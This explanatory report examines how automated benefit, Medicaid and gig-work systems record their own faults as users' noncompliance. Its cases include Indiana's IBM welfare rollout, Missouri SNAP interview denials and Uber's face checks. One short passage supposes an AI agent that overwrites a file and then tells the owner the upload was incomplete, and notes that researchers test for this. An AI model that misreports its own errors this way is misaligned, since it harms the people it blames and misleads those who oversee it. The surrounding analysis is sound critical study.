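# How deployed AI systems come to blame users for their own failures

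## What counts as blaming the user for a system's failure?

Public agencies and companies pay benefits, manage accounts and enforce deadlines with automated decision systems, software that makes or largely determines decisions about people. Some follow fixed rules and others use a model trained on data. More recently, organisations have added AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools and acting on other systems. All of this software sometimes fails, and some of the failures are recorded as the user's fault. "User" here means anyone who deals with the system or is subject to its decisions, including a benefit claimant who had no choice about using it.

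In an invented case, a woman who receives a housing benefit gets a letter asking for her latest payslip. She photographs it and uploads it to the agency's website a week before the deadline. The website shows a confirmation, but the program that should attach the image to her file stops partway, and the image stays in a holding folder that no caseworker opens. On the day of the deadline a second program checks her file, finds no payslip, ends the benefit and enters the reason "failure to provide information".

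That reason is a noncompliance code, an entry recording that a user did not do something required. Her loss is a procedural denial, because the agency has withdrawn a benefit over an uncompleted step without finding her ineligible. The entry is also false, because a system fault stopped the payslip from reaching her file. A system fault is a failure caused by the software, its data, its rules or the organisation running it. Misplaced blame is a record or statement that the user caused a failure when a system fault caused it.

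Software can blame a user without any intention to do so. The second program checks whether a field is empty on a certain date, and the only label its designers supplied for an empty field means that the woman did not send a payslip. The program can establish only that the file contains no payslip. Because the definition depends on whether the label is true, and not on anyone's motive, an investigator can in principle check the label against the trace, the step-by-step log of what a system or agent received, did and produced. In this case the trace would contain her upload and its time.

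### Where the blame appears

The code in the record matters because other programs and officials act on it. A caseworker who opens the file a year later reads that the claimant did not cooperate and has no particular reason to doubt it.

The notice sent to the user is separate from the code, though it is often a template that the code selects, and its wording can be vaguer or harsher than the code's. In Indiana, for example, lost documents were described as "failure to cooperate". The user usually has only the notice to use in working out what went wrong. The woman in the example would probably conclude that she had sent the wrong file or sent it too late.

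An organisation can also blame users in its statistics and public statements. An agency adds up its noncompliance codes and announces that thousands of people lost benefits because they did not return their paperwork. Any false entry about one person then becomes part of a claim about a population. Judging the accuracy of that total requires the false-blame share, the fraction of noncompliance codes that are actually due to system faults, which can't be found by counting the codes.

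The newest place to look for blame is in what AI agents write. An agent composes its explanation instead of picking it from a list, so it could overwrite a file and then tell the file's owner that the upload was incomplete. Researchers now test agents for this. Correcting the blame in one place may not correct it elsewhere. For example, a clerk may restore a benefit and delete the code that assigned the blame, while last quarter's published figure remains unchanged.

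### Several causes, and two ways of being wrong

When a required document such as a payslip is missing, the user may never have sent it. The fault may also lie in the system's software, data or rules, or with the operator, meaning the organisation and its staff, who may have lost an envelope. Outside circumstances can be the cause too, such as a postal strike or a bank that will not issue a statement. "System fault" here covers faults in the software, data or rules as well as faults by the operator. Often a failure has more than one of these causes.

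Steven Benito Romet told the Dutch police in November 1995 that his driving licence had been stolen that September. Between then and March 1997 the Dutch vehicle agency registered 1,737 motor vehicles in his name without his consent, apparently on presentation of the stolen licence, according to the European Court of Human Rights judgment as reproduced on lagen.nu. The problem had at least three causes: thieves or their customers used the licence, the agency kept accepting it, and Romet applied for a replacement only in 1997. The authorities prosecuted him over the cars and charged him vehicle tax. They also fined and detained him for "failure to comply" with orders that arose from other people's offences, and stopped his welfare benefits because they reasoned that a man with so many cars had ample means, according to *European Court* by NJCM, a Dutch human rights organisation. The phrase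 "failure to comply" may have been literally accurate if he did not carry out the orders, but the orders rested on registrations that should never have existed. We therefore have to ask whether the requirement was properly the user's to meet, as well as whether the user met it.

Problems with ordinary benefit claims can also have mixed causes. Holler and Tarshish, in *Administrative Burden in Citizen-State Encounters*, interviewed twenty Israelis who had claimed disability or income support. Some had to submit documents several times, either because they had left something out or because officials had lost the papers. One woman waited two years for a back payment because of a single missing document. She may have failed to submit it, but by her account nobody told her it was missing. Interviewees tended to hold the agency responsible even for their own omissions, so neither side's account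 should be taken as settling the cause. All twenty eventually succeeded in their claims, and the researchers found them partly through Facebook groups and advocacy organisations, so the interviews cannot show how common each cause is. They do show that a form with room for only one reason can leave out part of the cause. When user and agency both contributed, a code that names only the user partly misplaces the blame, so anyone counting such codes needs a category for mixed cases.

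Whether a decision is right is also a separate question from whether the reason given for it is true. Suppose the lost payslip showed that the woman had begun to earn more than the benefit allows. The agency was then right to end the benefit, but the reason it gave is still false. That reason leaves a mark for noncompliance on her file and leads her to look for a payslip when she might want to check the income calculation. Suppose instead that she ignored the letter but still qualified. The reason is then true and the blame is not misplaced, though an eligible person has lost her benefit. Whether that decision is wrong depends on whether one judges it by the deadline or by the purpose of the benefit.

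Some false entries about users also don't accuse them of anything. Another of Holler and Tarshish's interviewees received too little in some months, or nothing, because the agency wrongly believed she earned 20,000 shekels a month. Officials admitted the confusion when she went to correct it. This was an error about her income, not a record that she had failed to do something.

### The work of complying and the work of correcting

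Administrative burden is the costs people bear in learning about, applying for and keeping a public service. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides these into three kinds. Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists, who qualifies and what they must do. In surveys the paper cites, 43 per cent of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American wage supplement, did not know about it. Compliance costs are the forms, renewals and documentary proof. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and loss of control over one's affairs. Tampere University's *Struggling With Digital Administrative Burdens* quotes a Finnish participant in group discussions with people in mental health rehabilitation who believed that officials asked for information "because they think I'm cheating", a suspicion that a false noncompliance code would confirm.

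Moynihan and colleagues did not treat burdens as bad in themselves, since a programme for people on low incomes needs paperwork to establish who is eligible. They also argued that politicians can raise or lower burdens to change a policy without openly debating it. Herd and Moynihan went further in a later book, which its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, describes as showing that burdens result from deliberate policy choices. So the people who chose a system's deadlines and forms may have intended the burdens, even if the software has no intentions.

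A burden on the user is not by itself a system fault. If the woman in the example gives up because the form is too long, "failure to provide information" is accurate, even if the form is poor. If the letter demanding a payslip arrives after the deadline, the system is at fault, because nobody could have complied. People disagree about the cases in between, such as a form that a careful person can complete but many people get wrong.

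Online services make it harder to tell a user's mistake from a system's failure. *The hidden costs of digital self service* describes how self-service moves both tasks and responsibility from officials to citizens. When a clerk took a payslip over the counter and misfiled it, the mistake was plainly the clerk's. Now the user submits the payslip herself, and a breakdown at that step looks like her mistake.

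In *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence*, Widlak and Peeters (2020) examine what happens after the breakdown. They argue that research had overlooked agencies' own errors as a source of burden. Citizens bear both the consequences of an error, such as the loss of a benefit, and the effort of getting it corrected. Their example is a Dutch woman whose troubles began when the police made a registration error about her stolen car. They argue that information technology makes such cases worse because many organisations now share data, so a mistake in one office turns up in others. Holler and Tarshish found that the Israeli claimants' hardship often came more from the effort of correction than from the original error.

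In *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, Young, Compton and colleagues (2023) likewise count errors that affect service recipients as a form of burden, and link these errors to programme complexity. They expected automation to improve accuracy in simple programmes and worsen it in complex ones, which include most welfare programmes.

Misplaced blame makes an error harder to correct. If the entry had read "document not found", the woman could have phoned for help. Instead, she has to contest an accusation, and the evidence that would clear her is in the agency's logs.

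### Pilot error and the moral crumple zone

Accident investigators faced a similar problem in the 1940s. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) reports that the term "pilot error" appeared more and more often in American accident reports during the Second World War. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, an Army psychologist, had to find out why the crews of several aircraft types so often pulled up the wheels after landing when they meant to pull up the flaps. He noticed that the two controls were side by side and, in most cases, were identical switches or nearly identical levers. On another aircraft, the C-47, the controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. A quick wartime fix put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control, and crews of the modified planes stopped retracting their wheels by mistake.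 Roscoe wrote half a century later and largely from memory, so "never" and "stopped" may be slightly exaggerated. Still, if changing the switch makes the error go away, the switch was a cause of the error, even though a person operated it.

Two other psychologists, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, studied 460 errors that pilots made in using controls. In a passage quoted in The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022), they noted that accidents attributed to mechanical failure usually went to engineers at the time, while those attributed to pilot error went to the people in charge of selection and training. The label therefore determined who would try to fix the problem. If an accident caused by a badly placed lever was labeled "pilot error", it went to people who could not change the lever's position.

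Their companion report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covers 270 errors in reading instruments. In 36 of them, a pilot misread the three-pointer altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. Only 11 involved forgetting to check an instrument. Both experienced pilots and cadets made these errors, and Fitts and Jones concluded that better design should eliminate most of them. But they had assumed from the start that design was behind many so-called pilot errors, and they relied on accounts that pilots volunteered. Their figures are good evidence that certain dials mislead people, but they don't reliably measure how often a crash was the pilot's fault.

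*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies this idea to automated systems. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a human with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, "accidentally or intentionally", when the system malfunctions, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the stall that followed. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified time to take over. The autopilot had not malfunctioned under those rules, so the only malfunction left to find was the pilots'. A list of closure codes that includes "failure to provide information"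 but not "agency lost the document" has much the same effect.

Elish does not claim that the humans in these cases did nothing wrong, or that every complex system has a crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the software and its manufacturer. The public heard of it only after investigators had spent months assigning the fault. Applying the idea to benefit claimants also goes beyond Elish's main examples, in which the person blamed was at the controls. A claimant has less control than any pilot, which strengthens the comparison. But Elish expects moral crumple zones to form after highly publicised accidents, and a missing payslip gets no publicity. There is no commission of inquiry either, so there may be nobody to correct the first account.

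The accident investigator Jerome Lederer, whom Elish quotes, objected in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident occurred. He wanted separate categories for error caused by the aircraft's design, error from ignorance, deliberate bad practice, and error caused by the environment. "Failure to provide information" has the same defect, because it covers a claimant who threw the letter away, one who never received it, and one whose payslip is in a holding folder.

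## How does a fault inside the system become the user's noncompliance?

An agency's request for a document goes through eight steps. A program generates a notice, the post or a website delivers it, the user responds, the agency receives the response, and software or a clerk matches it to the right file. A program then checks the deadline, closes the case if the file lacks the document, and assigns a reason code. In the invented housing-benefit case, the payslip was lost at the matching step. A fault at any of the four earlier steps, or a claimant throwing the letter away, could also have left the file without a payslip on the day of the deadline.

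### Sending the request

An agency's first mistake can be to ask for something it does not need. States periodically renew people's coverage under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and should use the data they already hold before sending anyone a form. In 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the programme, found that many states were doing this incorrectly. Georgetown CCF's *CMS reveals states are incorrectly processing ex parte renewals* (2023) explains the fault "as best we can tell". When one member of a household appeared ineligible, a state would send the renewal form to the whole household. If nobody answered, everyone lost coverage for procedural reasons, including children whom the state's own data showed to be eligible. Thirty states reported the fault, and nearly 500,000 people were due to regain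 coverage, according to AHA's *Medicaid, CHIP coverage reinstated nearly 500,000 improperly disenrolled* (2023). Their files presumably recorded an unreturned form, just as they would for someone who had ignored a form the state needed.

An agency knows when it dated a letter but often not when, or whether, the letter arrived, so its rules have to presume a date of receipt. The Federal Register's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a CMS rule, does this for the new Medicaid work requirement. Many adults must now work or volunteer for 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or qualify in some other way. When a state cannot verify this, it sends a notice, and the person has 30 days from receiving it to prove compliance or an exemption. The rule counts the notice as received five days after its date unless the person shows she did not receive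 it by then, for instance because she was in hospital.

Some presumption of this kind is hard to avoid, but it requires a person to prove that a letter did not arrive when she may not know that one was sent. If the next letter arrives, she will probably find out from that one, which ends her coverage. People may also have to prove facts that no document records. CMS gives the example of someone who looks after disabled parents and is unlikely to have any document showing it. States must accept other information in such cases, though each state decides what is sufficient.

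### Getting an answer through

Sometimes the user tries to respond and cannot. Applicants for SNAP, the US food aid programme once called food stamps, must complete an interview, and many in Missouri depend on a state call centre for it. The Community Voice's *Missouri social services violates food assistance law* (2024) reports that callers to the interview line waited more than an hour on average in late 2023. After 30 days the state automatically denied any application without an interview, even if the applicant had called repeatedly without getting through. Around half of the state's SNAP denials were for failure to complete an interview.

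Federal rules require the agency to reschedule the interview if the household contacts it within the 30 days, as *Holmes v. Knodell*, the 2024 federal ruling against the state, explains. But an applicant who cannot get to an office has to make that contact through the same call centre. Judge Douglas Harpool concluded that the denials reflected the department's inadequate process, not the applicants' eligibility. A year later he found that the state had made "no progress", according to KCUR (2025).

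*Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program*, published by the plaintiffs' lawyers at NCLEJ, gives some of the state's own figures for March 2025. The average wait was almost 50 minutes, and the phone line recorded 50,488 "queue deflections" and 15,896 "customer disconnects". These are counts of calls, and one applicant may account for many of them. "Customer disconnect" may accurately describe a caller hanging up, but it leaves out the wait that came first.

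The Pitch's *‘Broken system’* reports Missouri's answer, which is that applicants wait less if they pick up the state's automated call. The state usually calls only once, and the lawsuit said that applicants often miss the call because they do not know when to expect it. Some of the people denied surely never tried to arrange an interview, so "around half" is not the share who were falsely blamed. Phone logs could help to separate those people from the ones who tried, but the automatic denial on day 30 is issued without checking them. Any deadline that keeps running while the phone line or website is unavailable has this problem. A program could pause the deadline during an outage, but somebody would first have to connect the outage records to the deadline check.

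### Getting the answer into the file

The agency can fail to record a document the user has sent, and not only because an upload broke. A scanner may pull two pages through as one. A letter that arrives on Friday and sits in a tray until Tuesday may get Tuesday's date, which makes it late. If a clerk or a program misreads one digit of the case number, a payslip ends up in a stranger's file.

The program that checks the deadline looks only in the user's file. A missing payslip shows that the user didn't send one only if everything users send reaches the right file. Designers can easily build in that assumption without noticing, because a database field is empty both when an event never happened and when nobody recorded it. Some agencies have gone further and treated a lack of response as a sign of fraud.

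Under the Federal Register rule, a state counts as "unable to verify" a person's work if its data sources return nothing about it. The state must then send her a "notice of noncompliance", which it may include with the renewal form. A woman who works full time for an employer missing from the state's data could therefore receive this notice before anyone has asked her a question. CMS points out that the word "noncompliance" comes from the statute, that the notice works much like a request for information, and that it is not a finding against her. The state must also search all its reliable data first, including data on exemptions, and keep her covered during the 30 days she has to respond. If she does not satisfy the state in that time, the final notice must explain that she "failed to" make a satisfactory showing, even if the state mislaid her payslip.

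### Closing the case on time

Staff could look for the missing document before closing the case, but time limits discourage it. For most Medicaid applicants, a state has 45 days from the application to notify them of a decision. A denial meets that deadline just as an approval does, but a case kept open for a search may miss it. CMS believes, based on what it calls anecdotal information, that states ordinarily give applicants less than 30 days to answer a request so that the state can decide on time. Its new rule therefore lets a state exceed 45 days when the compulsory 30-day response period makes this necessary. The exception does not cover time staff spend looking for a payslip the state has lost.

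Time limits serve a good purpose, because delay also harms applicants without insurance. Agencies can add checks before they close a case. Nebraska was the first state to apply the new work requirement, and its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, said in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that staff review every denial several times before it goes out. Reviewers may find the payslip if they search the unmatched documents, but if they only reread the same empty file, they will agree with the first reader.

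Early reports from Nebraska are concerning. Clinics and advocacy organisations describe a rollout full of problems in *Nebraska Rushed Medicaid Work Rules* (Pradhan, 2026). PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* relays an account of someone the state wrongly disenrolled at renewal, when the 30-day period should have protected everyone. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reports that people were losing coverage more because of paperwork than because of a lack of work. The finding does not settle whether the enrollees or the state mishandled the paperwork.

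### Which reasons the list allows

The last step is choosing a code, and the result depends heavily on which codes are available. If the only code for a missing document is "failure to provide information", a caseworker who suspects a scanning fault cannot record that suspicion. Official categories can also be too broad to show who was at fault. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, uses "procedural disenrollment" for a procedural denial that ends someone's Medicaid, whether the person ignored a form or the state lost it. According to the *Order on remedies* (2025), Missouri has been reporting how many applications it denied because of "the failure to conduct timely interviews", a phrase that describes an agency that does not answer the phone at least as well as it describes an applicant who does not call.

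A better list would record what the agency has established and reserve the accusation for cases in which somebody has checked. It might look like this:

| What the agency has established | Code |
|---|---|
| The notice arrived, the phone line and website worked, and no intake log contains a response | User did not respond |
| An intake log contains the response, but the file does not | Agency received the document and did not file it |
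| The website, phone line or scanner failed before the deadline | System fault may have prevented a response |
| The post returned the notice, or nothing shows that it arrived | Delivery not established |
| The user sent part of what the agency needed, and the agency lost part | Mixed cause |
| Nobody has checked | No document on file, cause unknown |

Even the first row is uncertain, because an upload can fail before any log records it. An agency that ends a benefit also normally has to give a legal reason, and "cause unknown" is a weak one. Separate fields for the legal ground ("no proof of income by the deadline") and the cause would solve this. Busy staff might choose "cause unknown" every time, but that would still be more accurate than choosing "failure to provide information" every time. A program could also fill in several of the rows from delivery records and outage logs. A letter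 that says "we have no payslip on file; if you sent one, tell us when and how" would also help the user by giving her a reason to look for her upload receipt.

### How many of the codes are false?

A system that loses only a few responses can still produce a high proportion of false codes. Suppose that a fraction *r* of users respond to a request and that the system loses a fraction *L* of the responses. The users who responded and whose responses disappeared are a fraction *rL* of everyone, and their noncompliance codes are false. The users who did not respond are a fraction 1 − *r*, and their codes are true. Dividing the false codes by the total gives:

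false-blame share = *rL* / (*rL* + 1 − *r*)

If 90% of 10,000 people respond and the system loses 4% of responses, it loses 360 of the 9,000 sent. The other 1,000 people never respond, so there are 1,360 codes, and 360 of them (26%) are false. The table gives the result for other response rates.

| Users who respond | False codes | True codes | All codes | False-blame share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
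| 60% | 240 | 4,000 | 4,240 | 6% |
| 90% | 360 | 1,000 | 1,360 | 26% |
| 97% | 388 | 300 | 688 | 56% |
| 99% | 396 | 100 | 496 | 80% |

Each code becomes less reliable as more users comply. When the response rate rises from 90% to 97%, most of the true codes disappear because fewer people ignore the letter. The false codes increase slightly because more responses pass through the same faulty intake. The ratio of false codes to true ones is *L* × *r*/(1 − *r*), which grows very quickly as *r* approaches 1. With *L* at 4%, false codes outnumber true ones once more than about 96% of users respond. The same effect occurs in screening for a rare disease, where even a test that seldom errs can produce mostly false alarms because hardly anyone has the disease.

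People inside the agency can easily miss this. The intake manager can truthfully report that 96% of responses reach the right file, and the total number of codes has fallen by half, which looks like progress. A caseworker who learned the job when 60% of people responded would have seen that those with this code had nearly always ignored the letter. If the caseworker still assumes this about each person with the code, that assumption will now be wrong more often than not.

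The 4% is an illustration and not a measurement. To estimate the real share, an agency has to check a sample of its codes against the traces. The formula also rests on several assumptions:

- Every user received the request. People whose notices never arrived count as non-responders in the formula, so it understates the share. If 1% of the notices in the 90% example went astray, and 90% of the remaining people responded, the share would rise from 26% to about 32%.
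- Nobody recovers a lost response before the code goes on the file. A reminder may prompt the user to send the payslip again, which lowers the effective *L*. It helps less if the cause persists, such as a wrong case number printed on the form.
- Each code has a single cause, and every response is adequate.
- *L* is the same for everyone and does not change with *r*. If the system lost 8% of responses from people who send photographs from old phones, their share at a 90% response rate would be 42%, though they were just as diligent as everyone else.

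### When a model makes the match

The program in the housing-benefit case followed a fixed rule, but agencies increasingly use models trained on data for the matching step. Six US states plan to use AI to process documents and match data for the Medicaid work requirement, according to an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, reported by CBS News. A model that sorts scanned documents could label a blurred payslip "other", and the deadline check would then find no payslip. In an identity check, a model scores how alike two photographs are, and a threshold turns the score into "match" or "mismatch". A low score may mean that the photographs show different people or that the light was poor. If the system stores only "mismatch", its record doesn't show which of these happened.

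Pa Edrissa Manjang was a courier for Uber Eats in the UK. Couriers had to take selfies to use the app, and Uber compared these with their profile photographs. On 30 April 2021, Uber emailed him that it had permanently suspended him after receiving information that he had shared his account "on multiple occasions". Less than three hours later, Uber messaged him again to say that he had failed the face check. He denied sharing the account, called the algorithm racist and asked for a person to look at the photographs. Uber replied that the decision stood because of continued mismatches.

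Uber later gave a different explanation, which the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2022) summarises. Manjang had passed all 36 of his checks by computer and all but one of his seven checks by human reviewers. The exception was a selfie from December 2020, which the reviewers judged not to be him. Uber then asked him to register a substitute, meaning someone else who was doing his deliveries. When he did not, Uber logged a "verification failure" against him. But if the selfie did show Manjang, it showed no substitute for him to register, and Uber had treated the reviewers' mistake as his failure to comply. In April 2021, Uber's systems flagged four login attempts whose times and locations suggested that more than one person was using the account. Uber said this triggered the deactivation.

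Uber restored his access in September 2021 because it could no longer view the December selfie to confirm the failure. Uber later recovered the selfie and concluded that the image was dark but probably did match. It also conceded that the support staff who answered his complaints had no access to the face-check records, and that it could not determine what review, if any, had taken place.

Manjang and Uber never agreed on the cause. He blamed biased face recognition, while Uber blamed human error and the log-in flag. The judge refused to throw out the claim and largely confirmed that refusal in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2023), without deciding who was right. Manjang eventually received a payout, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. The case therefore does not prove that a face-matching model failed, but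 it is much better evidence of how a doubtful mismatch turns into an accusation of misconduct, since most of the facts about that come from Uber's own defence.

Uber had good reason to check its drivers' identities. In 2019, Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's private hire drivers, found that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other people's Uber accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. But only 21 of 90,000 drivers were found sharing access, according to a letter from the drivers' union and two campaign groups quoted in Computer Weekly's *TfL under fire for relying on Uber facial-verification data in licensing decisions* (2021). If a check caught all 21 and wrongly flagged one honest driver in a thousand, an invented rate, it would produce about 90 false accusations, and 81% of the drivers it flagged would be innocent. Uber said that at least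 two people review the photographs before it removes a driver, which should catch some of the errors. But repeated checks make a false accusation more likely. With one error per thousand checks, an honest courier who takes 43 of them, as Manjang did, has about a 4% chance of failing at least once, if the errors are independent.

Uber had to tell TfL when it dismissed a driver, so a driver who was falsely accused could lose his licence as well. In July 2021, magistrates ordered TfL to reinstate a driver whose licence it had revoked for identity fraud after a failed face check. According to Computer Weekly, whose report drew partly on notes by the driver's solicitor, the magistrates found that TfL had relied solely on Uber's evidence and had not done any investigation of its own. Another driver, Abdifatah Abdalla, said that Uber had accused him of sharing his account after the app detected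 two sign-in attempts from different locations. TfL revoked his licence a month later, so he couldn't drive for other apps either until a court ordered TfL to return it.

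## How did lost documents become "failure to cooperate" in Indiana?

Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, called his state's welfare system the worst in America. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise it, but cancelled the contract less than three years later. The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) explains that the state wanted to reduce fraud and costs and to let people apply online or by phone without meeting a caseworker. The new system covered Medicaid, food stamps and TANF (cash aid for poor families with children).

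Under the old system, each caseworker had a set of families and guided them through their applications. Wu and Meyer (2023) report in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that the new system put tasks in a computerised queue, and that applicants spoke to a different operator each time they called. About 1,500 of the 2,200 employees of the state's welfare agency, the Family and Social Services Administration (FSSA), moved to the contractors' call centres. Contractor staff did the initial processing, and state employees still made the final decision on each case.

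Applicants faxed their documents to a processing centre in Marion. IBM wanted every record in electronic form, so people also had to resubmit documents the agency already held on paper, and some could not find them in time.

The system started in 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007 and expanded to 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. Problems appeared immediately in the first 12. The state halted the expansion in January 2009, with 59 of its 92 counties on the new system. Two months later it sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including wrongly categorised scans and letters that clients never received. The state gave notice in October 2009 that it was ending the contract, and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices.

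### Missed calls and vanished faxes

The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?* describes what happened in Muncie, the largest city in the first group of counties. Applicants spent 20 or 30 minutes on hold, and some ran out of mobile phone minutes and could not receive a call back. They were then denied benefits for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility". So many faxes disappeared that advocates nicknamed the processing centre "the black hole in Marion". If a single page of a long fax was illegible, or a worker had indexed it to the wrong case, that was enough for a denial. A caseworker who knew the family might have asked for a clearer copy, but staff were no longer allowed to help on their own initiative.

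Wu and Meyer, citing a 2018 book by Virginia Eubanks, report roughly 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost documents by early 2009. The two figures may not count the same thing, since an unprocessed document may only be delayed, although one still unprocessed at the deadline helps the applicant no more than a lost one. Neither figure can be converted into a number of false denials, because one applicant might send dozens of pages.

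In the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization*, Louise Cohoon described how her 80-year-old mother in Terre Haute lost $97 a month in Medicaid support because she had not called an eligibility line on a particular day in 2008. Her mother was in hospital that day with congestive heart failure. Relatives supported her for months until legal aid lawyers got the benefit restored. She had not called, but the system was wrong to treat that as a sufficient reason to cut her off.

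Sheila Perdue's case is clearer, because she seems to have done all she could to cooperate. She has severe nerve damage in both ears and hears poorly on the phone. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), FSSA told her in December 2007 that she had to renew her food stamps and Medicaid, which required a phone interview. She took the call on time, could not make out the questions, and asked for an interview in person. The interviewer refused. She then took her papers to an FSSA help centre and asked for help with the forms, but got none and filled them in as well as she could. Months later, according to the ACLU of Indiana, the civil liberties group that represented her, FSSA wrote that it would end her benefits for "failure to cooperate". The account of her efforts is her own, but the state offered no facts to contradict it.

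In another lawsuit, reported by Courthouse News, the plaintiffs said that denials for "failing to cooperate" rose from 8,036 in May 2007 to 17,919 in May 2008. The increase coincides with the rollout, but the figures come from one side's complaint. The code may also have been accurate for some of the extra denials, if people missed a deadline because the new process was harder.

### The dispute between Indiana and IBM

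In its lawsuit against IBM, the state made the more serious claim that documents went missing, cases piled up, and workers began routinely denying applications to reduce the backlog, according to the Los Angeles Times. Wu and Meyer, again citing Eubanks, add that call centre workers sometimes recommended denials early to make their work look more timely, then told applicants to reapply or appeal, either of which could take months. Early denials would have improved the timeliness figures even if nobody found the missing documents.

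The contract gave the contractors some reason to do this. IBM paid penalties for missing certain timeliness targets, but penalties for inaccurate processing were to begin only once the system was running in every county, which never happened. These terms make the accusation more believable, but they don't show how often staff issued early denials or explain why the state employees who made the final decisions accepted the recommendations.

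IBM replied that applications had surged unexpectedly. "Our contention has always been there weren't enough caseworkers," its spokesman said. The state blamed IBM's supervision of Affiliated Computer Services (ACS), the subcontractor that had built the call centre and staffed the first stage of processing. After dismissing IBM, the state gave ACS a new contract worth $638 million. The law firm that sued IBM for the state also represented ACS, so there is reason for some caution about the firm's account of which company was at fault. The governor's former general counsel said he had simply hired the best litigators he could find.

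The courts took nine years to settle the dispute. In 2012 the trial judge, David Dreyer, found that the state had not proved a serious enough breach of contract and awarded IBM $52 million in total. "Neither party deserves to win this case," he wrote (Law360, 2012). An appeals court reversed his finding on the breach in 2014. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court also found that IBM's failures, taken together, were a material breach, one serious enough to justify ending the contract. IBM executives had admitted that the state had reason to be dissatisfied. In *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld damages of $128 million for the state. The state owed IBM $49.5 million for equipment and other fees, so IBM had to pay about $78 million.

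IBM's explanation for the delays may still have been partly right. The trial judge found that the recession, which more than doubled the state's unemployment rate, and the floods of 2008 had contributed to the early difficulties. The state had also expanded IBM's work 11 times. The Supreme Court refused to accept the recession and floods as excuses because IBM had not used the contract's procedures for requesting changes or reporting a disaster. That decision settled who had to pay, but the surge in applications could still have contributed to the delays. For an applicant whose fax disappeared, it made little difference whether IBM, ACS or the state was responsible, because their failure was recorded as hers.

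### What the notices left out

Perdue's lawsuit became a class action about the letters that FSSA sent when it denied or ended benefits. Each letter gave the person's name, the programme, the application date, a phone number, and one or more reason codes with a standard explanation. The plaintiffs challenged six codes, including 315, "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", and 484, "Failure to cooperate in verifying the value of resources". The letters did not say which document was missing.

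The state argued that applicants already had this information because, after the interview, they had received Form 2032, on which FSSA ticked the kinds of evidence it wanted, such as proof of bank accounts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this. A list sent before the decision could at best help applicants guess why the agency later denied them, and the court held that leaving people to deduce the reason "is no process at all". Offering a phone number was not enough either, because the state had the duty to explain. The court held that the letters violated the constitutional right to due process, which here means fair notice and a real chance to respond. It also noted that a fuller explanation would be little burden on the state, because the agency already knows why it denied a claim.

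Leaving out which document is missing matters most to an applicant who sent everything. Suppose she faxes twelve pages, one of them a bank statement, and the processing centre loses the statement. She receives a letter saying that she failed to cooperate in verifying her resources. She checks her copies and finds nothing missing. Her fax receipt shows that twelve pages went through, but she can't tell whether FSSA lost one, couldn't read it, or wanted a different document. She can resend all twelve, which may be lost again, or appeal without knowing what she has to disprove. If the letter had listed the March bank statement as missing, she could have replied with the receipt and a copy.

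An agency can't report losing a document if it doesn't know it lost it, but it can name the document it believes is missing. The applicant may then be able to show that she sent it. The Supreme Court relied on earlier federal rulings that made a similar point. Judges had warned that people tend to assume a government agency has its facts right, so without stated reasons "many of the mistakes that will inevitably be made will stand uncorrected".

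The plaintiffs lost on a second question, whether Indiana could deny food stamps for "failure to cooperate" at all. Federal law bars a household that "refuses to cooperate", and the plaintiffs argued that only a refusal could justify a denial. Two lower courts agreed. A federal regulation also seems to support them. It forbids a denial if there is any question whether the household refused or "merely failed" to cooperate, and directs the agency to assist the household instead.

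The Supreme Court read that regulation together with others on delays to mean that an agency must deny an application at once if the household refuses to cooperate. If the household only fails to complete the process, the agency can deny the application on the 30th day or keep it open. The delay counts as the household's fault only if the agency has already given all the required help.

This last condition should protect someone whose documents the agency has lost, provided that somebody checks whether the agency did its part. But the plaintiffs had argued only that "failure to cooperate" was an unlawful ground, not that FSSA applied it wrongly under the federal rules. The court therefore approved the ground without deciding whether any particular household had failed to cooperate.

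Perdue herself largely won. The state had argued that she had to show she would have received the benefits if not for her disability. The court replied that nobody can know whether an applicant qualifies until she has been able to apply, so the agency must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people during the application. It did not require FSSA to give her a caseworker, though the trial court had ordered that.

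### How far enrolment fell

The economists Wu and Meyer used the unfinished rollout as a natural experiment. IBM's system had reached 59 counties but never the other 33, so they could compare the two groups before and after the change. They had records on nearly 3 million benefit recipients, linked to tax data. They left out Indiana's two most populous counties because neither was a good comparison for the counties with the new system.

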